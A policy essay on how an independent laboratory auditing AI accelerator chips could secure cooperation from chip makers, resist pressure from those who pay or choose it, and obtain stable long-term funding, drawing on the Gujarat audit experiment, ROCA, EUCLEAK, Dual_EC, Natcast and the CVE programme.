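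Export licences are currently the strongest means of getting AI chip companies to cooperate. Under rules issued in November 2026, companies need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the rules were another hurdle, but that his company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Chip makers would probably accept an audit if it shortened the wait for a licence. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) would also cover chips that change hands within a foreign country.

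Buyers can also require audits for domestic sales, which export rules don't cover, but a single buyer has little leverage while chips are scarce. If all the large buyers jointly insisted on an audit, the maker would have nowhere else to sell, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a supplier's products could lead to an antitrust case. A consortium would be safer publishing a standard, as the S.A.F.E. programme does, and letting each buyer decide whether to require it.

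A statute could cover every sale and bind the foundry and other suppliers, although it would take years to pass and the industry would fight it. The EU already has a similar law, the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which is due to apply from December 2027. It lets market authorities demand the design and development data they need to check whether a digital product meets its security rules. A European public laboratory could obtain this data through those authorities, even for American chips.

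### Signs of real cooperation

No form of pressure can force a company to be candid. For years, Huawei sent only part of its code under an agreement meant to give Britain a full view, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) discovered that code was missing only when it tried to rebuild the product. A laboratory should therefore judge a chip maker by results that the laboratory can check.

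The audit of HCSEC suggests measuring cooperation by the share of requests that the company answers on time. The laboratory could publish that figure every quarter, along with the share of firmware releases it has matched. With a cooperative maker, matching should become a routine part of each release, which had not happened with Huawei by 2019. How long repairs take and whether they work also matter.

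The laboratory should also buy devices without telling the maker. Suppose it rebuilds one firmware release for an accelerator, then buys 59 of these accelerators from dealers in several countries and installs that release on each from the maker's public download site. If the firmware on all 59 matches the rebuilt version, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of devices would receive different firmware, provided the purchases were a fair sample. This check costs far less than imaging because the laboratory can resell the undamaged devices. The check would not detect a maker that sent altered firmware to a single target.

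Finally, the maker must accept reports it dislikes. The contract should give it a fixed time to correct factual errors in the report and fix flaws in the chip, but no right to stop publication or choose which results appear. If a maker refuses those terms, the laboratory can publish the refusal, buy the chips and test them anyway.

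## Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

A right to publish protects only the findings a laboratory chooses to record, and a laboratory that depends on chipmakers for its income has a reason to record fewer. Suppose it makes a profit of $100,000 on each evaluation, and a customer plans five more. Reporting a serious fault would delay the customer's launch, and the customer may then take its evaluations to a competing laboratory, which would cost the first one $500,000 in profit. The buyers who would benefit from the report do not pay for it and cannot tell how thoroughly the laboratory looked for faults.

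A laboratory can favour a vendor without lying, by quoting fewer days for the attack team, accepting a narrow definition of the product, or leaving an odd measurement unexplained. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) argue in *How Certification Systems Fail* that vendors will look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Strict laboratories complained of losing business, and the researchers knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence.

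### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best measurement of this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that makes its more polluting plants hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants there. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

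Under the new rules, each plant was assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not use payment to bargain with the auditor. Engineers then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures agreed with the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. For particulates (soot and dust), 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements did. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

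Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment can't show which change caused the results, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Fear of a repeat measurement might have produced the same results even if plants had kept choosing their auditors. Testing every combination of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks would have required eight groups of about 59 plants, which might have been too small to detect anything but large effects. The accuracy bonus started a year later, but its effect is also hard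 to isolate because the auditors had by then had a year to get used to the repeat checks.

In chip testing, the closest parallel to the Gujarat audits is firmware matching, since a second laboratory can rebuild the same code and compare the hash at little cost. Attack testing is harder to police, because when a second team fails to break a chip, the team may have been lazy or unlucky, or the chip may be secure. The same reforms would probably achieve less for chips, since auditing in Gujarat was very poor to begin with, whereas a certification body already questions most Common Criteria reports. Still, chip testers are unlikely to be immune to a pressure that distorted most of the readings in Gujarat.

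### Certified chips that later failed

Three well-known failures involve security chips that had passed formal evaluation. The oldest concerns Taiwan's national identity cards. Bernstein and colleagues collected more than two million public keys that the cards generated and broke 184 of them. Just over half of the broken keys shared a prime factor with another key, which anyone can detect with Euclid's algorithm. According to the researchers' own web page, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the card's Renesas chip held a German certificate at level 4 with additions, after T-Systems tested it. The fault may lie in the way the card used the chip, which a certificate for the chip alone would not cover.

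ROCA, published in October 2017, was a flaw in a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. RSA encryption relies on two large random primes. To find primes faster, the library used a formula that gave a 256-bit prime only about 99 bits of randomness. That was still too many to guess, but *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec and colleagues, 2017) showed how to exploit the primes' structure. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size, would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and less time if the attacker rented many. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

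*ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the Czech research group that found the flaw, reports that from at least 2012 the vulnerable library was in devices certified under FIPS 140-2, the American cryptographic standard, and at Common Criteria level 5 or above. Ansper (2017) pointed out in a talk about Estonia's affected identity cards that the fast method of generating primes had no known weakness when the chip was certified. An evaluator could still have noticed the missing randomness and asked why Infineon had departed from published methods.

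EUCLEAK is harder to excuse. Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab found that another Infineon library took slightly longer to process some secret numbers than others when it signed a message. Infineon had disguised each number by multiplying it by a random 32-bit mask, but a computer can try all 4.3 billion masks. An attacker has to open the device and record its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes. Finding the private key then takes between an hour and a day, according to *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025). The vulnerable chips included the one in the YubiKey 5, a popular hardware key for logging in to computers.

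Roche counted 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports for 18 Infineon chips over 14 years. The chips had passed at the strictest level of resistance to attack. Researchers had warned about timing leaks since the 1990s, and both repairs he suggests, a longer mask and a calculation that always takes the same time, are standard practice. But the attack took skill. Roche's first attempt failed, and he succeeded only after fully reverse-engineering the code.

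If each of 80 evaluations had independently had a 5% chance of finding the leak, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. So either each one's chance was much lower than 5% or, as seems likely, the evaluations weren't independent. *sec-certs* (2023), a study by the archive project of the same name, found that the laboratory that first evaluates a product usually does the later evaluations too. For example, TÜV Informationstechnik tested both an Infineon chip that BSI (2026) certified under the new European scheme and an Infineon controller with BSI certificates going back several versions. Reusing a laboratory's earlier results saves everyone money, but it also repeats any oversights in them.

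| Case | Evaluation passed | Could evaluators have known what to look for? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese cards | Level 4 with additions | Yes, shared factors are easy to find | Too little testing of the finished card |
| ROCA | Level 5 or above, and FIPS 140-2 | Only partly, since nobody had published the attack | A new attack on an unpublished method |
| EUCLEAK | About 80 certifications, up to the strictest attack level | Yes, timing leaks were a standard concern | Difficult analysis, probably with much reuse of old results |

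None of these cases proves that a laboratory softened a report to please Infineon or anyone else. A different payment system would probably not have caught ROCA, because even an honest laboratory with unlimited time would have had no published attack to try. Publishing the prime-generating method might have helped, since cryptographers outside the evaluation could have studied it years earlier. For EUCLEAK, the obvious remedy is to send the chip to a different laboratory now and then.

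Updating the certificates also took time. By the time of Roche's talk in March 2025, Infineon had patched the library but issued no public statement. BSI told heise online (*EUCLEAK*) that it had issued new certificates for three security modules with corrected software and was still analysing other products. In his slides, Roche marked nine new certificates "Vulnerable ECC Library". It is unclear from the slides whether those certificates covered the old library or warned customers against it.

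A flaw missed in one chip can affect many certified products. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products depend on one another, found that more than 10% of all Common Criteria products rely on a dozen chips. Paying a second auditor to check those chips would be sensible.

### Is the incentive really to blame?

Murdoch and colleagues also described failures in which the formal safeguards never operated. They tested the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal whose maker advertised a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case and use a paperclip to tap the line that carried customers' PINs. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the result, because British banks ran their own version of the scheme without that step. The researchers couldn't learn the laboratory's name, so nobody could threaten to revoke its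 licence.

Another of their examples shows that a strict test can cover the wrong thing. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to guard keys, passed FIPS 140 at the highest level. Its physical defences were excellent, but nobody had evaluated the banking software that ran on it, and an attacker could extract the keys with a few permitted commands.

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, comes closest to a reply from inside the profession. He evaluated products at an American laboratory and objects that the economic critics treat an evaluation as a black box. He attributes much of the trouble to a badly drawn boundary around the product, claims copied from an earlier version, or documents that don't match the build. A certificate also applies only to the configuration that the laboratory tested. Patel draws on one laboratory and a few years of practice and doesn't estimate how common each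 problem is.

His account weakens the idea that laboratories simply sell passes. But he also says that marketing departments, and consultants looking for the smallest claim to evaluate, often set the boundary of the evaluation. The same incentive therefore operates at an earlier stage. *sec-certs* gives the example of a Hikvision network camera whose evaluation assumed the local network was always safe. The certification report said that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to it.

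*sec-certs* found that, for most kinds of requirement it examined, products that met stricter ones had fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities. This may partly reflect the companies that seek the stricter certificates, since a firm that can afford one probably has better engineers. Even so, it is evidence that certification is not merely for show. The paper also argues that laboratories paid by the vendor have an incentive to certify products that should fail.

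Assigning laboratories at random would not stop a chipmaker from setting the audit's boundary dishonestly if the chipmaker still wrote the list of claims. The US scheme for Common Criteria partly addresses this problem, as Patel describes, by requiring every product in a category to meet the same published profile, "no more and no less". For a location check on an AI chip, the profile would have to include the key storage, the firmware and the network messages, even if the chipmaker objected.

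### Dual_EC and the conflicts of a state

A public laboratory doesn't need to keep customers happy, but its government may want some products to stay weak. Dual_EC was a random number generator that relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could know a secret number linking them. With that number and a short stretch of output, an eavesdropper could predict everything the generator produced next, including the keys that protected a conversation.

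*NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014) confirms that the National Security Agency supplied the generator. Kelsey worked at NIST, which published Dual_EC as part of a standard in 2006. Two Microsoft cryptographers publicly explained the possible backdoor the following year. NIST told everyone to stop using Dual_EC only in 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the backdoor was deliberate. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept the secret number. Kelsey judged that NIST had had many reasons to reject or change the design. As with any flaw in a reference design, testing could not have protected buyers, because a faithful copy of Dual_EC met the standard.

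NIST asked its outside advisory committee to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's experts blamed "shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" for the inclusion of Dual_EC despite known concerns, according to NIST's account of the July 2014 report. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* quotes one of them, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, who thought the direct damage might be small because few people had used Dual_EC, but called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable".

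The law requires NIST to consult the NSA. The committee said that NIST could still take the NSA's advice but had to be able to judge it and reject it when necessary. It recommended more openness, more technical staff, and a review of the consultation requirement wherever it got in the way. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) contrasts NIST's small technical staff with the NSA's resources and quotes the committee's chairman calling the job "mission impossible". A civilian chip laboratory that borrowed its experts from the NSA would have the same problem, because its own staff would not understand the NSA's advice well enough to reject it.

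State testers can also do mediocre work even when nobody is conspiring. Before commercial laboratories took over, the NSA evaluated computers itself under a rulebook called the Orange Book. A panellist at a National Academies workshop recalled that people thought a C2 rating, one of the Orange Book's grades, "meant something, but it didn't".

### Remedies for each kind of laboratory

The Gujarat reforms deal with how auditors are paid and chosen. A public-interest laboratory would also need the right to publish its findings and a board that stays in place longer than the people who object to them. The details of these protections depend on who could pressure the laboratory.

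| Form | Choosing the tester | Pooled fees | Repeat tests | Publication | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Lots drawn among its own teams and contractors | A budget outside the export-licensing office | A university or foreign laboratory | The sponsor may delay for a fixed time but never edit | Fixed terms, with dismissal only for cause |
| Independent nonprofit | An outside panel picks some of the targets | Donors pay into a general fund | A commercial laboratory | A duty in the charter and every contract | No veto for a donor or official |
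| Industry consortium | The consortium assigns the reviewer | A levy on members | A reviewer with no member as a client | The summary appears whether or not the maker agrees | Outsiders whom members can't remove |
| Licensed laboratories | The certification body assigns the laboratory | Makers pay the certification body, which pays the laboratory | A public laboratory | The scheme also publishes failures and withdrawals | A fixed term for the head of the certification body |

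The remedies work better together. If the scheme repeats 10% of evaluations, and a repeat exposes a hidden fault half the time, a laboratory that hides a fault has a 5% chance of getting caught. For the laboratory that stands to lose $500,000 in future profit, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make concealment unprofitable, and few laboratories could pay that. If the scheme also assigns the laboratory and pays it from a pool, the chipmaker can no longer reward it with more work. The remaining temptation is to save staff time. If that saves $50,000, a penalty of a little over $1 million would be enough.

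The regulator must also be willing to impose the penalty. If licences are never at risk, no number of repeat tests will frighten anyone.

A laboratory should be penalised if it skips a test in the agreed plan or if its report leaves out a fault that its own measurements show, but it would be unfair to punish it for missing a future flaw like ROCA. Enforcing these penalties requires good records. Patel warns that a recording can prove that a device rejected a forged login but often not why, so the second team also needs the first team's notes. *sec-certs* recommends automated tests with openly available tools, because outsiders cannot repeat current evaluations while they are confidential.

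Someone outside the scheme can also repeat a test. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how a request in late 2024 led NCC Group to work on reproducing EUCLEAK. A chip scheme could commission such work routinely.

Under random assignment, a chipmaker could no longer leave a slow laboratory, and it might have to show its layout to one that also works for a competitor. Letting it refuse one laboratory per product, with a written reason, would probably be enough to address these problems. Perhaps only two or three laboratories are able to image an advanced chip, in which case each would get a large share of the work even if it did it badly. The scheme should therefore pay a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, or send more work to laboratories that do well in repeat tests.

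The length of fixed terms also matters, because it affects how many seats one president can fill. If nine board members serve nine-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a president can fill only four seats in a four-year term. With six-year terms and three vacancies every two years, the president could fill six and control the board. In the United States, even a statute may not protect members of a public body from dismissal. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two board members out of office while they challenged their dismissal, although the law allowed dismissal only for cause. A nonprofit's charter is safer from that kind of interference, but an unhappy sponsor can still withdraw its funding.

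An outside check on independence, like the one Ernst & Young provided at Huawei's British centre, is useful under every organisational model. However, accountants can only look for signs of pressure, and can't tell whether an engineer ended an examination early.

### A blind test of honesty

Planted faults could reveal that, but a test of honesty has to look like ordinary work. In the trial between rival states, laboratories would know they were taking part, because that trial would measure what they can find.

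An organiser could build 48 small security devices from open-source parts and plant five faults in each. The faults might include an open debugging port, acceptance of old firmware, or code that differs from the source the maker supplied. Decoy companies would submit the devices to laboratories for review. The laboratories would have agreed beforehand, perhaps as a condition of their licences, that some customers over the next two years would be decoys.

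| | No repeat tests | Repeat tests announced |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays the laboratory | 12 devices | 12 devices |
| The scheme assigns the laboratory and pays it from a pool | 12 devices | 12 devices |

A lottery would assign each device to a group. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this one separates the effect of repeat tests from the combined effect of choice and payment. Separating choice from payment would take more groups. In the top row, the decoy company would mention its tight launch date and the three products it hopes to send next year.

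A missed fault doesn't prove dishonesty, because the laboratory may lack the skill to find it. Each laboratory should therefore review some similar devices in an open round, where it knows about the test and earns a bonus for every fault it finds. Suppose the laboratories find 90% of the faults in the open round, but report 88% when the scheme assigns them and 65% when the company hires them. A lack of skill can't explain the last figure, so the missing 25 points must come from weaker effort or from not reporting faults they found. The laboratories' raw records would help show which.

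If the true reporting rates were 90% and 70%, about 60 faults under each arrangement would usually be enough to detect the difference. This design has 120, which leaves a margin in case faults in the same device or laboratory are correlated. The 48 reviews would cost $2.4 million at $50,000 each, less than the sample of 299 chips at $10,000 each.

The organiser could test a government laboratory, nonprofit or consortium for bias by sending it identical devices under different company names. Half of the devices, chosen at random, would appear to come from a company the laboratory has reason to favour: a supplier the sponsoring agency is about to use, a donor, or a member of the consortium. The rest would appear to come from a company with no ties to the laboratory. If the laboratory reports fewer faults for the favoured company, or takes longer to publish them, the difference measures its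 bias. Companies with ties to the laboratory would have to lend their names and keep the test secret.

The organiser should include some clean devices as well. Otherwise a laboratory could get a perfect score by calling everything faulty.

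## How the laboratory would be funded for decades

The decoy experiment would have a one-time cost of $2.4 million, while the laboratory would cost about ten times that every year. It would need this funding for decades because each new generation of chips needs its own checks. Unstable funding also makes a laboratory easier to pressure, because a director who needs a sponsor's approval every year has a reason to delay a report the sponsor will dislike.

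### What one year would cost

Associated Universities estimates that its proposed laboratory would cost about $40 million to start and $20–25 million a year after that, with 100 to 150 staff. The annual budget comes to $200,000 per person for the smaller laboratory and about $167,000 for the larger one. It must cover salaries, buildings and power, which would leave little for new microscopes or for chips to use in destructive testing.

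The budget below adds the costs of replacing equipment and buying chips to the upper estimate, although Associated Universities may already have counted part of them. It assumes that half of the starting money buys equipment, which the laboratory replaces every eight years. It also assumes that the laboratory buys five specimens of each of 20 chip models at $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues cite for an H100. Five specimens of a model are enough to look for a change in the masks.

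| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Operating budget | $25.0 million |
| Replacing $20 million of equipment every eight years | $2.5 million |
| Five specimens of each of 20 models | $3.0 million |
| **Total** | **$30.5 million** |

Searching for alterations that affect 1% of a shipment requires examining 299 chips, which would add $9 million at this price. The military or a large buyer could order and pay for such a search separately, which would keep it out of the core budget.

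Inflation would slowly shrink a laboratory funded by a fee, charge or grant fixed in dollars, even if no one decided to cut its budget. If prices rise by 3% a year, $30.5 million will buy in 20 years only what about $17 million buys today.

### Six sources of money

The table shows what each source would have to provide if it covered the whole $30.5 million alone.

| Source | What it would take | What could interrupt it | Who gains influence |
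|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | One line in a federal budget | A new administration or a late contract | The sponsoring agency |
| Test fees | 102 evaluations at $300,000 | Customers leaving for another laboratory | The companies under test |
| Membership dues | 200 members at $152,500 | Large members resigning | The largest members |
| Charge per chip | About $35 on each of 880,000 chips | Falling sales or new export rules | Whoever sets the charge |
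| Philanthropy | Repeated grants of a size rare in this field | A donor's change of interest | The donor |
| Endowment | About $760 million, paying out 4% a year | Poor investment returns | The founding donor, then the board |

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved roughly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. A charge of $35 would add about 0.1% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator, and a company would owe the same amount whether its chip did well or badly in the audit. But relying on export sales would be risky, because a laboratory funded by a charge on those exports would have lost most of its income almost immediately when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China. A charge that also covered domestic sales would provide much steadier income, though Congress would have to pass what amounts to a small tax.

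The table's figure of 200 members is the number of companies and academic institutions that registered with the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a federal research project. Split equally, membership dues would be $152,500 each, which universities could not pay, so the large companies would have to pay more. If ten of them covered half the budget, each would pay about $1.5 million a year and could put pressure on the laboratory by threatening to resign.

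An endowment protects best against pressure, because the donor cannot take the money back. It also requires raising by far the most money, although the sale of UL Solutions shares, in the testing industry, raised more than the laboratory would need. To pay out 4% a year and keep up with 3% inflation, the investments would have to earn about 7% a year. A laboratory with a guaranteed income can also grow slow or irrelevant, and nobody outside has much power to correct it.

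### Whether fees could take over within five years

Once fees had replaced public money, within five years, the laboratory that Associated Universities propose would have "no funding guarantees".

The $300,000 fee in the table is in line with current prices for evaluating cryptographic modules and smart-card chips. Capacity might not be the obstacle. Britain's Huawei centre completed 46 evaluations with 39 staff in 2019, and at that pace 100 people could complete about 118 a year. However, the British team mostly tested software, and some of the new laboratory's staff would be writing standards or doing research.

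Demand is the harder problem. Judging from the number of modules in process and the time each takes, the American and Canadian cryptographic programme completes roughly 190 validations a year, or eight per laboratory, even though federal agencies are required to use validated modules. The new laboratory would need about 12 times as many customers as the average laboratory in that programme, without a comparable rule to create demand.

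If the laboratory completed no paid evaluations in its first year and then 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the next four, fees would total $30 million over the five years, against running costs of $152.5 million. That would be quick growth, given that the Huawei centre reached 46 in its ninth year. A funder would have to cover the remaining $122.5 million as well as the $40 million needed to start. In the fifth year, fees would pay for only about 39% of the budget.

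The laboratory could instead charge much more. At about $1.5 million each, 20 evaluations would cover all its costs. The maker of an AI accelerator could easily afford that fee, which is about the price of 50 H100s, if an export licence depended on it. But few companies design such chips, and if one of them sent 12 of the 20, it would supply 60% of the laboratory's income. The laboratory would no longer need money from Congress, but it would depend heavily on that customer.

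Imec, a nonprofit chip research centre in Belgium, is a better guide to how long it takes to replace government funding. It began in 1984 entirely on government money, and by 2024 industry provided 75% of its budget (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*). If industry's share had risen evenly over those 40 years, it would have been about 9% after the first five. Imec's work is also easier to sell, because it helps companies make better chips, whereas an audit may only find flaws in them. NTC, the Swiss testing institute, also hoped to stop relying on its canton's money within about five years, but it did not manage to.

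The five-year target therefore looks unrealistic unless a law or licence rule creates the demand. A founder should plan for at least a decade of public or donated money and not rely on fee income before then.

### What philanthropy could cover

Longview Philanthropy, which funds work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, has offered $2–10 million in total for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Even $10 million would fund the laboratory for only about four months, and the call is open to many applicants.

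Longview's funding would also cover only part of the laboratory's work. Longview would consider surveys and position papers on detecting backdoors, but it does not prioritise direct work on the problem, so chip imaging is a poor fit. It is seeking attacks on the security features of leading chips such as the H100, including secret-key storage and the start-up firmware check, and on new location checks and tamper-resistant enclosures. It also wants results that convince observers with no technical background.

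This is close to what an attack team at an audit laboratory would do. At $200,000 per person per year, $10 million would pay 25 people for two years. A small team could buy its own chips and publish first results for later funders to judge. But the grant could run out just as the engineers have learned to work together.

Longview Philanthropy is also considering a seed grant of $2–10 million for a focused research organisation, a dedicated team with one technical goal. The team would have two or three years to try to build working versions of the flexible mechanisms that Aarne and Petrie describe. A fixed end date suits a prototype, but an auditor has to check every later firmware update.

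The call requires anyone who attacks a new mechanism to work closely with the researchers developing it, which speeds up repairs. Evidence of vulnerabilities is as welcome under the call as proof of security. But if one donor pays for both the design and the attack on it, outsiders may suspect that the donor hopes the design will survive. When an audit laboratory tests a project that one donor funded, it should ask a different donor to pay for the test.

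### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

Far larger sums did little to protect the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress required the Commerce Department to establish the centre, and the law lists "metrology for security and supply chain verification" among its research areas (metrology is the science of measurement). The centre could therefore have paid for much of the research that a chip laboratory needs.

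In 2023 the department chose to have an independent nonprofit, Natcast, run the centre. This was meant to protect long-term research from yearly budget fights. Work Shift, a news site that covers workforce training, reports that industry leaders wanted the centre to be a "neutral, trusted, and science-driven player". The awards to Natcast came to $7.4 billion, virtually all of its funding. An agreement of 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president, made Natcast the centre's operator for ten years. The department had to make payments in advance, every year and whenever Natcast reached a milestone, and could end the agreement only for certain reasons.

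Few nonprofits could hope for stronger terms, but these lasted seven months. Insiders told Zhang that the department's new leaders withheld approvals from the start, which delayed research awards and three planned facilities. On 25 August, Commerce Secretary Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast that the agreement was void. He argued that the previous administration had created a corporation to act as a government agency, which federal law forbids unless Congress specifically authorises it.

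The Justice Department had earlier told Commerce that the plan was legal, then found errors in its own reasoning, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Natcast laid off all its employees and ceased operations in September 2025. Commerce took back most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had been spent on shutting down, including on leases.

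The dispute was partly about control. Lutnick called Natcast "unaccountable". Natcast replied that the department reviewed its work every week, month and quarter and approved its operating budget. A former board member told Zhang that the department could veto every programme. Heavy oversight had therefore reduced Natcast's freedom without protecting it from the charge that it was unaccountable.

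Two related awards on ordinary terms were no safer. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit, had a $285 million award to run an institute for virtual models of chip production, and more than 100 members had joined. In December 2025 Commerce ended the award "for convenience", under a standard clause that lets the government stop without alleging fault. The institute closed, and the corporation laid off more than two-thirds of its employees. In a separate programme for chip packaging, one recipient kept completing milestones from May 2025 to February 2026 without being paid for them, then stopped work.

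Research by NIST's own staff fared better. GAO counts 65 projects, on which Commerce had spent about $347 million by December 2025. One is complete and 64 continue, including work on 3D imaging of features below a chip's surface, which could be useful for security. On this evidence, a team inside the government may be more likely to survive a change of administration than a nonprofit that depends on the same department. However, such a team would not necessarily be independent, and NIST has lost many employees.

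Commerce issued a new charter in April 2026 under which it would run the centre itself. A month later its officials had not contacted the departments and the science agency that the law requires to take part. GAO found no plan detailed enough to show how the centre would meet its legal requirements, and estimated that the centre had lost at least two years of planning because of the change. The department agreed to write such a plan.

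People will be harder to replace than the plan. One former official told Zhang that almost everyone at Commerce who had overseen the centre left during 2025. Another thought carrying out Natcast's plans would take 200 to 300 people, many with technical expertise. Companies that spent years helping to design the centre may not volunteer again.

### The CVE funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a much smaller programme, nearly stopped because of a single contract. It gives each publicly known security flaw a standard identifier, so that everyone warning about or repairing a flaw knows they mean the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the government, runs it under contract to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

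In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its CVE program contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. It told the journalist Brian Krebs that it would add no new entries after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* reported that CISA granted the extension the evening before the deadline.

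CISA later denied that money had been the problem. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* called it "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved in time. That is only slightly reassuring, because a late contract renewal can stop a service as completely as a budget cut. An unsigned renewal would likewise leave a chip laboratory's customers waiting for firmware reviews.

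The CVE programme's funding now seems safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the programme used to compete for whatever money CISA had left over, and that sources say it now has a protected place in the agency's budget. But the terms are secret. MITRE has refused to show the contract to a member of the programme's board, and one insider called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The public cannot tell how long the money will last or what CISA may demand in return. A chip laboratory should publish its funding agreements, because foreign governments will otherwise assume the worst about them.

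The scare also had lasting effects abroad. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own system of identifiers, and some Europeans are reluctant to send technical data to a programme that depends on US money. In the US, the search for other funding became less urgent once the contract was safe. CVE veterans had launched a foundation to secure the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence", Government Technology reported, but by March 2026 the foundation was reconsidering its plans. A laboratory should look for its second and third funders while the first is still willing to pay.

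Congress may give the cyber vulnerability programme a firmer legal basis. A proposed amendment would write CISA's role into the 2027 defence package (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The programme can have both a firm legal basis and room to adapt if the law fixes who pays and for how long but leaves the technical methods open.

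### What a funder could promise in advance

Congress could authorise the laboratory by name, which would remove the legal objection that ended Natcast, but this would not guarantee funding. The law requires a National Semiconductor Technology Center, yet Commerce had spent only about 5% of the $11 billion that Congress gave it for chip research. A statute for the laboratory should therefore name the paying agency, the yearly amount and the payment date.

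The funder could also commit money several years ahead. Under a rolling five-year agreement, it would pay for the current year and extend the agreement by another year. If it decided to leave, the laboratory would have four years to find another funder, whereas MITRE's users had about a day's notice. A foundation can sign such an agreement freely, but a federal agency generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided. Congress would therefore have to appropriate several years' funds at once.

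No promise replaces a second payer. Suppose that the $30.5 million came from these sources:

| Payer | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| US government, by appropriation or chip charge | $12.0 million |
| Several other governments | $9.0 million |
| Fees for 20 evaluations at $300,000 | $6.0 million |
| Donors | $3.5 million |

An appropriation and a chip charge count as one payer here, because the same Congress could end both. If the US government withdrew, a reserve of $24 million would replace its funding for two years. The same reserve would last a little over nine months at a laboratory with a single funder, about as long as the packaging project went unpaid. However, taking the foreign money would probably prevent the laboratory from getting a US facility clearance.

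The reserve should come from surplus fees and unrestricted gifts, which are harder to reclaim than the main sponsor's money. A sponsor may be able to take back money it has already paid, as Commerce did when it recovered most of its advance to Natcast. Giving to the reserve may be the best option for a donor who cannot afford to run a laboratory, because a gift of $10 million would cover more than a third of it.

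Part of the reserve should be set aside for severance pay. When funding looks doubtful, the engineers with the best offers from chip companies will probably leave first, and a laboratory can lose its imaging team before any funding is cancelled. The laboratory could promise every employee six months' pay if it closes. For 125 people with an average of $150,000 in salary and benefits, that would take about $9.4 million. The promise should apply only to those who stay until the closing date, so that the laboratory can finish the audits it has begun.
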